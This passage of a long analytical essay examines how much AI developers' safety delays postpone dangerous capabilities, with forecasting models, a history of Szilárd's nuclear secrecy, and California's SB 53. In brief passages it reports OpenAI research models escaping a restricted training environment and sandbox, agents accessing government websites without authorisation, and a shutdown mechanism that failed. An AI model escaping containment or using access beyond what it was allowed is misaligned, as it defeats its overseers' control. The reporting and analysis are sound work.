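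A different writer could as easily imagine university researchers raising the alarm in 2020, with no safety-branded companies to confuse the argument. Ngo thinks this freedom to choose an alternative history is the main problem, because people with money and prestige at stake can always find one that makes their work look helpful. He declines to say confidently that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and proposes treating appeals to such histories as rationalisation unless the speaker has a record of integrity. A reader objected that there is no good alternative to thinking about what would have happened otherwise. This seems right, since Ngo's own charge that safety researchers sped up AI is also a claim about what would have happened without them.

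Ngo's other, more practical suggestion is that people state in advance which beliefs their decisions rest on, and say publicly when events prove those beliefs wrong. For RLHF, a useful statement in 2017 would have covered which labs were likely to develop it next, by what year, and what OpenAI's researchers hoped to learn before then. Habryka and Christiano could then have checked those predictions in 2023, instead of relying partly on Habryka's memory of old conversations, which he warned might be wrong.

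## How much a six-week delay in training postponed

Critics of the research on human feedback said it had brought powerful AI forward by weeks. In the autumn of 2026, two AI developers delayed their own training for safety reasons, and forecasters tried to estimate how much this would postpone powerful AI.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed *pretraining* its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. No incident prompted the decision. He called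 six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and they are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving model capabilities to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), says this work included fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning training data and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own.

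OpenAI's pause was shorter: the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) links the pause to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and it promised to resume only when confident of having "additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had already paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

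OpenAI had a known fault to repair, so an assessor can check whether it had done so by 1 October. Anthropic's delay is harder to check, because we know when training is due to start but have only the company's word for when it would otherwise have started. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. The company's internal schedule from before the decision would be better evidence than either argument. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are meant to have roughly the access of an employee, and they could ask to see that schedule.

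### From six weeks to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modeled the six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a small underestimate.

The model represents AI progress as a loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Capability depends on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Researchers find those improvements by running experiments, and AI helps them, first by writing code and later by choosing which experiments to run. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to estimate when AI will take over programming by starting from how much it already speeds up programmers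 at AI companies.

A pause in pretraining interrupts only part of this loop. The company keeps adding chips, and its researchers keep testing ideas on a smaller scale. In one variant of the model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year regardless of how the research goes. At that rate, a company has about 13 per cent more computing power after six weeks. The January run can therefore use more computing power and better methods than a November run could have, and should produce a better model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls those unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang", and for this reason prefers restricting the use of a new model to delaying the training of the next.

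What the company does lose is six weeks of the new model's help. Suppose research proceeds at speed $v$ with the current model and would proceed at a higher speed $w$ with the next one. If the next model arrives $D$ days late, researchers fall behind by $D(w - v)$, and at speed $w$ they need

$$D\left(1 - \frac{v}{w}\right)$$

days to catch up. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 42-day delay would cost 21 days. A cost of two to three days corresponds to a model that makes research 5 to 8 per cent faster. The AI Futures model is more complicated than this formula, but the comparison shows what someone has to believe to accept so small a number.

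Recent figures make this believable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from a METR report that by November AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In one calculation they assume the figure was 1.2 in May. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over that period is about 8 per cent every six weeks, so researchers whose models are six weeks out of date would lose about three days. But the delayed model would have come into use some months later, when each improvement may add more, so the loss could be larger.

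### Why a wait can cost more than its own length

In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to a different kind of delay. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. He recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

AI Futures estimated the effect on two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can do nearly all white-collar work better than the top experts. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used AI Futures' model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, a later milestone than either.

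| Length of wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Superintelligence is delayed by more than twice the length of a single wait, even though research continues during each wait with the best model already in use. This is because the company waits again after every new model, and the time lost in each wait delays all the later models.

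A simplified example shows how the losses add up. Suppose that producing each new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and that each new model doubles the speed. The company finishes model B on day 120, using today's model A. It then has to wait 14 days before B can help. In that time it does 14 days' worth of work with A, which B could have done in seven, so it finishes model C seven days late. The same thing happens with each new model:

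| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 14-day wait | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | day 120 | day 120 | 0 |
| C | day 180 | day 187 | 7 |
| D | day 210 | day 224 | 14 |
| E | day 225 | day 246 | 21 |
| F | day 232.5 | day 260.5 | 28 |

The 14-day rule has delayed model F by 28 days, whereas a single six-week delay to B would have delayed it by 21. This is roughly why Lifland thinks the short wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would matter more than the delay in pretraining. The example also shows why later milestones slip further. Without the rule, the company would replace model E after a week, so two weeks without E's help is a serious restriction. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

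The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by all of this. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway progress from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days if research stopped each time. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that because research continues during the waits. Gould and Bostock also point out that Amodei's September essay had hoped for "an extra year or two", and even their figure of 126 days is only about a third of a year.

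### How far to trust the numbers

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures model, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model is right. The model also failed recently. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues investigated why and reached no strong conclusions. If AI helps research more than the forecasting model assumed, going without the newest AI model slows research more, and the estimated delays are too short.

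In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gives a reason to suspect the opposite error. He compared forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task length from one widely used extrapolation was 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. This doesn't refute the figure of 1.7, because task length isn't the same as research speed. But if AI contributes less to research than the group thinks, a company loses less by going without its latest model.

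The forecasts vary widely. Depending on the method, Lifland and colleagues date the Superhuman AI Researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. When ronbodkin changed only the assumption about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a result has real value, the date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved from June 2027 to February 2029. An estimated effect of two or three days is more reasonable than this spread suggests, because the forecasters compare two runs of the same forecasting model, one with the delay and one without, and many errors in the date affect both runs equally. However, an error about how much the next AI model will speed up research affects the difference directly.

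As with the wait for another team to develop RLHF, a small chance of a long delay can account for much of the expected cost. With an 80 per cent chance that the delay costs two days, and a 20 per cent chance that it costs 21 because the next model would have doubled the speed of research, the median is two days but the expected cost is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 21 = 5.8 \text{ days.}$$

Lifland says the waiting-period figures are also medians of wide distributions. They depend on companies following the rule consistently. For the 60-to-90-day wait, his group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Anthropic's 14-day version is an experiment that the company can end. It covers only models that advance the frontier, and people could disagree about which models do.

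Whether the world gains any time also depends on Anthropic's rivals. Suppose Anthropic would have been the first to develop some dangerous capability, $L$ days ahead of the next company. If Anthropic alone sets itself back by $d$ days, the capability first appears $\min(d, L)$ days later. If another company would have been first, Anthropic's delay gains the world no time. A delay of two or three days is shorter than most leads, so it probably counts in full if Anthropic is ahead and not at all otherwise. But a company that set itself back by 126 days on its own could easily lose a lead of a few months, and the world would gain only the length of that lead. This is a good reason to impose the longer wait by law on every developer, as Amodei proposes.

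OpenAI's safety problems may have made Anthropic's decision to wait easier. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that they had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up less of its position by waiting than it would have in the spring.

### Security, practice and example

An estimate of when capabilities arrive leaves out what Anthropic does with the extra time. Amodei's main reasons for the delay were alignment and the security of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights.

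Suppose a theft would advance a Chinese developer by six to 12 months, the largest lead that Amodei thinks American companies usually have. Cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point would then set that developer back by an expected 1.8 to 3.7 days. That is about as much as the direct effect of the delay, and six weeks of work by more than 100 people could plausibly cut the chance by much more than one point. Anthropic could have moved those people without postponing the training, so only part of the benefit is due to the delay. But the delay does ensure that the new weights don't exist while security is too weak to protect them, which matters because later improvements can't undo a theft.

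Lifland also sees some value in 14-day waits as practice. A company that has waited after several models will have learned how to decide which models the rule covers and how to keep its researchers from using them, so it could manage a 60-day wait with fewer mistakes. OpenAI also got practice from a failure in September, when the mechanism meant to shut down its escaped model did not work, TechSpot reports.

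The largest claim for the delay is that other companies will copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks a leading company draws its rivals into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so he doubts the trade-off is a good one.

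It is too soon, in early December 2026, to know whether any other company will follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI's pauses in the autumn are not evidence of Anthropic's influence, because they came before Anthropic's announcement and after OpenAI's own accidents. It would be better evidence if a rival that had not had an accident adopted a waiting period after its staff or recruits asked for one. If Anthropic's example led just one close competitor to keep to a 14-day wait, the effect on dates could be several times that of the six-week delay.

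### When a later date is a different outcome

In Jonathan Bennett's original version of the forest-fire example, rain in April delays the fire from May to June. By the but-for test, the rain changed when the forest burned but not whether it burned.

Lewis's objection about the dinner that slowed the poison also applies to the claim that the June fire was a different event and that the rain was therefore a cause of it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's delay or a power cut at a data centre would be a cause of dangerous AI, because its arrival on a Thursday would be a different event from its arrival on the Monday before.

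But a delay can make a difference even if it doesn't prevent the outcome permanently. A surgeon who saves a patient's life has postponed a death, perhaps by 40 years, and we still say the operation made a difference. The value of a delay depends on what happens in the time gained. Suppose a village at the edge of Bennett's forest finishes clearing a firebreak on 31 May. A fire in May would have destroyed the village. The rain saved it by delaying the fire until June, when the firebreak could stop it.

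The same choice arises for Anthropic's delay. If the outcome is "dangerous AI arrives", then a delay of two or three days leaves it unchanged, and so does one of 126 days. If the outcome is "dangerous AI arrives before defences are ready", either could change it. Let $A$ be the date on which dangerous AI would arrive without the delay and $R$ the date on which defences would be ready. Suppose that the delay postpones the arrival by $d$ days and that the work done in the meantime brings readiness forward by $s$ days. The delay then turns a bad outcome into a good one exactly when

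$$A < R \le A + d + s.$$

Suppose the defences would be late, and equally likely to be ready on any day in the year after dangerous AI arrives. A delay of two and a half days would then have a $2.5/365$, or 0.7 per cent, chance of making them ready in time. If the work on security and alignment also brought readiness forward by ten days, the chance would be 3.4 per cent, mostly because of the work. A 126-day delay with no such work would give a chance of about 35 per cent. These assumptions are invented, but they show why a forecast of arrival dates isn't enough to determine the value of a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a similar point about a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation, whose choice depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

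The value of $s$ could even be negative. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI, so postponing the next model may also postpone the defences. If both dates move back by the same amount, the delay gains nothing. A waiting period avoids much of this problem because it bars a new model only from capabilities research, so safety researchers can study the model and work with it from the first day. If the outcome is described this way, a wait is better than an equally long delay in training, even if both move the arrival date by the same number of days.

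The value of a short delay depends mostly on how far away readiness is, on which Amodei and AI Futures disagree. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce them. Lifland writes that his group does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a delay of two days or 126 days will not be enough unless it leads to a much longer one. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

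## Whether secrecy about graphite hindered the German bomb project

Secrecy is another way to slow a rival down. People who want more secrecy in AI often cite a case from 1940, when American physicists withheld a measurement that might have helped Germany build a nuclear reactor. German physicists soon gave up on graphite, the material the Americans went on to use, and Germany built neither a working reactor nor a bomb.

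Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was behind the secrecy. In *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts looked for past efforts that resemble AI safety work, where people act many years ahead on a new kind of danger that most leading scientists dismiss, and found few reasonable matches, including Szilárd's efforts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws on those efforts in *Lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), to argue that AI companies should guard their methods as closely as military secrets.

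The records are also unusually good, so historians can check what the Germans knew and when. American investigators saved 394 secret German reports after the war. Soviet forces took other papers from the main German institute, and copies of those came back from Russia in 2004.

### Szilárd's two attempts

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) follows Szilárd's campaign for secrecy through letters and interviews. Szilárd had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. In January 1939 he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, which meant a chain reaction could follow if each split released enough new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" when Szilárd asked him to keep such work secret.

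By mid-March the Columbia physicists had detected the new neutrons, and so had Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia just as the Columbia group finished writing up its results. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. Leading physicists in Britain and Denmark were willing to join in.

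Joliot refused. In February Szilárd had written to him that a cable might follow, and when none came the French assumed the idea was dead and published their first result. They also doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and a mistaken news release had led them to think Americans had already announced the same discovery. In April they published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy.

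Szilárd's second attempt succeeded. Early in 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, came to agree with Szilárd, and Fermi complied. In June another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee was withholding everything it thought sensitive, with no help from the government.

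Weart thinks that if Fermi had published the carbon figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

### Two measurements of carbon

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A good moderator absorbs very few neutrons. Physicists express absorption as a *cross-section*, the effective target area each nucleus presents to a neutron, measured here in millibarns. The main candidates were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, had estimated carbon's absorption cross-section at 3 millibarns. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor could not work if carbon's cross-section was more than 7.8 millibarns.

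Anderson and Fermi's secret figure for carbon's absorption cross-section was 3.0. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg arrived at 7.5, give or take 1. They had built a sphere 110 centimetres across from the purest graphite Siemens sold in bulk and put a neutron source in the middle. Neutrons typically diffused 36 centimetres before the graphite absorbed them, instead of the expected 61, which implied a cross-section of 9.2 for the graphite. To see how much of this was due to impurities, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7, so they attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself and concluded that carbon was hardly suitable as a moderator.

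Bothe's team had missed the boron in its graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few atoms per million can spoil graphite, and much of it escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so the ash didn't contain it. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the experiment with modern data and put the absorption of Bothe's graphite at about 7.7 millibarns, compared with about 3.15 for pure carbon. Bothe had also used too low a value for how much carbon scatters neutrons, but so had Fermi. Park and colleagues think Fermi's absorption figure was close to the modern one mostly by luck, because errors in his method hid the effect of the impurities in his own graphite. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

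The Germans knew about the boron problem without Fermi's help. Georg Joos, at Göttingen, warned in March 1940 that boron was the most dangerous impurity in carbon. Another laboratory then found none in a sample of high-grade graphite, and Bothe relied on that result. Joos's colleague Wilhelm Hanle tested Bothe's graphite and reported in April 1941 to Army Ordnance, the weapons office in charge of the project, that it contained between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million. About 9 per million would have explained the whole gap between Bothe's figure and Heisenberg's. Hanle also suggested that some of the boron had escaped when Bothe burned the graphite.

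Army Ordnance still chose heavy water. Germany now controlled the Norwegian plant that had been the main producer before the war, and Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede*, explains that this made heavy water look cheap. Heisenberg thought a reactor would need about five tonnes. By early 1942 the Norwegians could make one tonne a year, and the Germans were preparing to raise that to four or five.

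In February 1942 Army Ordnance reviewed the project, decided it would not affect the war soon enough, and handed it to the civilian Ministry of Education. The physicists carried on with small experiments. Later that year the United States began an industrial programme that would cost $2 billion.

### What else stood in the way

Even without the secrecy, Germany would have had to find purer graphite. Park and colleagues compare impurities by the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons. The graphites that Fermi tested contained the equivalent of 1.4 to 3.4 parts per million of boron by weight, and Siemens's contained 6.6. The best American graphite came from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke made in Pennsylvania. Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, but the imports stopped in January 1940, about three months before Fermi's measurement. The company then turned to coke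 made from coal, which was less pure and also badly needed by German steelmakers.

The American project shows that the carbon figure was of little use by itself. Fermi had it for two years before his graphite came close to sustaining a chain reaction. In January 1941, two weeks before Bothe's experiment, he too burned some graphite, and he was puzzled to find less than half the absorption that its boron should have caused. Szilárd guessed that the boron was escaping, but a physicist at the manufacturer National Carbon thought this unlikely, and the company later declined to look for a way to remove the boron. The Americans succeeded only after they had found the Pennsylvanian coke and given graphite the highest priority in war production. Their first reactor started up on 2 December 1942.

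Cost is another explanation for the rejection of graphite, though historians disagree about how Army Ordnance saw it. Walker concludes from its 1942 report that officials thought Hanle was probably right and that very pure graphite would probably work, but that purifying it would be prohibitively expensive. In Park and colleagues' translation of the same pages, officials objected that purer carbon was "practically impossible" to produce. The army might have agreed to pay a high price if it had seen a trustworthy American measurement, but it would hardly have attempted something it considered impossible. On either reading, the army knew by February 1942 that Bothe's measurement was probably too high, and rejected graphite anyway.

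Expectations about the war mattered too, though they changed completely. For much of 1941 most Germans thought the war was nearly won, so nobody saw an urgent need for a new weapon. After the defeat outside Moscow that December, the army expected a long war and would support only research that was sure to pay off soon. A bomb project looked unnecessary at first and then unaffordable. (Some people have suggested that Heisenberg deliberately held the work back. Walker finds that he did not, although he could have pushed harder for a weapon.)

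Ord (2022) sets out the requirements for an atomic bomb as a tree, which shows how these explanations fit together. A country could make a bomb from enriched uranium or from plutonium. Plutonium required a reactor, and the moderator could be either graphite or heavy water. Let $K = 1$ if the people in charge know that pure carbon absorbs few neutrons, $P = 1$ if they can get many tonnes of pure graphite, $W = 1$ if they have enough heavy water, $E = 1$ if they can enrich uranium, and $C = 1$ if the state commits industrial resources. Leaving out the supply of uranium and the design of the bomb itself,

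$$\text{reactor} = (K \text{ and } P) \text{ or } W,$$

$$\text{bomb} = C \text{ and } (\text{reactor or } E).$$

| Factor | Enough alone to prevent a graphite reactor? | Enough alone to prevent a bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| The secret carbon figure | Only until someone in Germany corrected Bothe | No |
| Boron in German graphite | Yes, in practice | No |
| Cost and the shortage of coke | Probably | No |
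| No industrial commitment | Probably | Yes |

The second row includes the words "in practice" because a former student of Bothe's calculated in 1980 that a large enough reactor could have run on the Siemens graphite. Park and colleagues consider the necessary size impractical.

Publication could have changed $K$, but $P$ and $C$ were both 0. If the factors were independent, Germany's failure to build a graphite reactor or a bomb was overdetermined in the wider sense that it would have happened even with publication.

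The best argument that secrecy mattered is that the factors were not independent. If the Germans had been confident that pure carbon would work, they might have searched harder for it, and a promising reactor might have won the army over. Some evidence supports the first link. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director wrote to Heisenberg that the company could have made purer graphite at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably right and blamed the authorities' lack of interest. But the director was writing about graphite for scientific purposes, and the Americans used about 350 tonnes in their first reactor. Supplying a laboratory with a few purer blocks would not have shown that Siemens could produce hundreds of tonnes from wartime coke.

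The same question arises about keeping AI methods secret. Aschenbrenner estimates that stolen methods could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. If so, they are worth most to a developer that already has a lot of computing power. A developer without it would be more like Germany, which could have learned the carbon figure and still lacked the graphite. Secrecy also stops helping once a rival's own researchers have worked out the secret, as Hanle largely had within a year of Fermi's measurement.

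### What Grace concluded

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know whether Szilárd really had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* summarises Katja Grace's 2015 study of the question. Grace found that Szilárd made several important predictions that came true and caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results. She judged that the secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. It may not have made much difference in the end, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

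Both judgements can be right. In 1940 Szilárd couldn't know that Siemens's graphite was contaminated with boron or that the German army would lose interest. Withholding a number was a small sacrifice, and it would have mattered a great deal in some of the futures he had reason to fear.

MIRI also reports that the secrecy effort largely ended when Joliot refused to cooperate. That is true of the 1939 attempt, but Weart shows that a stricter system was in place by the summer of 1940. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the campaign had only modest success in its own time but got physicists used to reviewing papers for security before publication. The government later took over this practice, which developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Wellerstein considers this Szilárd's most important contribution.

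Wellerstein considers Szilárd's most famous act, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, much less important. It led to a small committee on uranium, but Wellerstein expects that another part of the government would soon have set up something similar. In this case the backup is easy to identify, since the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into uranium. The push for a bomb came in 1941 from British scientists, who had concluded that one was feasible and persuaded senior American officials.

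### Testing the explanations against the records

Historians can't rerun the war with the carbon figure published, but they can work out what traces each explanation should have left and look for them. Social scientists call this *process tracing*. Some traces are much more informative than others, and social scientists have names for two kinds of test.

In a *hoop test*, researchers look for something that would almost certainly exist if the hypothesis were true. Failing the test counts heavily against the hypothesis, but passing it gives little support. Secrecy could have hindered the Germans only if they would otherwise have seen the figure, which required access to American journals. They had access through Niels Bohr's institute in occupied Copenhagen. In March 1941 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported on a visit there. The institute had the *Physical Review* up to the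 issue of 15 January, and he photographed the most important articles and arranged for the German legation to copy new issues as they arrived. The secrecy hypothesis passes the test, but we would expect German physicists to read American journals whether or not the missing figure mattered.

Heisenberg's 1967 explanation, that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled Bothe's measurement, fails a test of this kind. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 per cent of air would have raised the absorption from 7.7 millibarns to 17.7. The impurities that Hanle found account for Bothe's corrected result to within 1 per cent, so there cannot have been a significant amount of air.

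In a *smoking-gun test*, researchers look for evidence that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. Finding it strongly supports the hypothesis, but its absence means little because people often leave no record of their reasons. Army Ordnance's 1942 report provides such evidence that Germany would have rejected graphite anyway. Its writers noted the boron in Bothe's sample and accepted that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than he had measured, but still ruled carbon out because they didn't believe anyone could make it purer.

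Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that Germany would have pursued graphite if Fermi had published, and suppose we start out 40 per cent confident in it. Let $T$ be the passage in the report. If $S$ is true, we might give a 10 per cent chance to finding such a passage, and if $S$ is false, 50 per cent. Then

$$P(S \mid T) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.12.$$

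Our confidence falls from 40 per cent to 12. If historians had searched the report and found no such passage, it would have risen only to 55 per cent. This is a smoking-gun test because finding the passage changes our confidence more than not finding it would have.

These numbers are illustrative, and the 10 per cent is the easiest to dispute. The army wrote its report a year after Bothe's experiment, when its physicists were already committed to heavy water, so officials may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. They may also have thought purer carbon impossible only because nobody had asked Siemens. Someone persuaded by this might raise the 10 per cent to 30, which would leave them 29 per cent confident in $S$. There would be strong evidence for the other side if a letter from 1941 showed that an official proposed buying purer graphite and a colleague cited Bothe's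 figure as the reason not to.

### Two ways to remove the secrecy

A historian who imagines the war without the secrecy should change as little else as possible, as with Lewis's closest possible worlds. The change should be something that could easily have happened at the time, and afterwards people should act as their records suggest they would have. It also helps to keep the story short, because each step adds uncertainty. For the carbon figure to lead to a German bomb, the Germans would have had to look for purer graphite, obtain hundreds of tonnes of it, persuade the army to commit itself, and finish before May 1945. Even if each step had a 50% chance given the ones before, which is generous, the probability of all four would be 1 in 16.

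Fermi wanted to publish his graphite measurement in 1940, so the smallest change that would have made it public is for Pegram to have kept his doubts to himself. Bothe would then probably have learned, before his experiment or soon after it, that the Americans had measured the same value that Heisenberg predicted. He would have suspected that his graphite was impure, and Hanle's finding of boron would have confirmed it. But Siemens would still have had no good coke, the Norwegian plant would still have offered heavy water, and the army would still have lost patience after the defeat at Moscow. Publication might have kept German physicists working on graphite for some months longer, but it is hard to see the project ending differently.

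Another small change would be for Szilárd to give up on secrecy after Joliot's refusal in April 1939 but continue his research. This is just as easy to imagine, since nearly everyone had told him that secrecy was hopeless. In 1940 the *Physical Review* would then publish his reactor calculations and Anderson's thesis as well as the carbon figure. Breit, whom Szilárd and his friend Eugene Wigner had convinced of the need for secrecy, might never set up his committee, so the puzzle of the missing boron might appear in print early in 1941. The German army could have learned from these papers that leading American physicists expected a graphite reactor to work, at a time when Germany was winning the war and had more resources to spare. A serious German graphite programme would then be a real possibility, though a bomb by 1945 still looks unlikely.

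German physicists worked out at least one of the withheld results themselves. In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, worked out that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. Szilárd persuaded him to delay publication, and Weart suggests that the paper could have given the Germans an essential clue. But Weizsäcker reached the same conclusion in a secret report that July, using published research. Secrecy might also have come later without Szilárd's campaign. By the summer of 1940, with France falling, physicists who had opposed censorship were changing their minds, and the American government took control of the research over the next two years. If the government would have closed the journals to fission research by the end of 1941 anyway, Szilárd's campaign kept about a year and a half of American work from German physicists.

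## A California law that required what companies had already promised

Szilárd's voluntary secrecy came before government secrecy, and AI safety rules have developed in the same order. By early 2025, most leading developers had published plans for managing catastrophic risks from their models. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring such plans. A company that would have kept its promises anyway might have behaved the same without the law.

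California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

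### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow the framework, and review it every year;
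- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Every covered developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the protection in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

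According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

Two clauses deal directly with what would have happened otherwise. One, the definition of catastrophic risk, excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a search engine as an alternative source, but not a rival's chatbot. Under this definition, none of the ten companies that had all dropped their biological filters could excuse itself by pointing to the other nine.

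The other clause concerns whistleblowers who sue. The employee has to show only that illegal retaliation was a contributing factor in what the company did to them. To escape liability, the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

### The promises that came first

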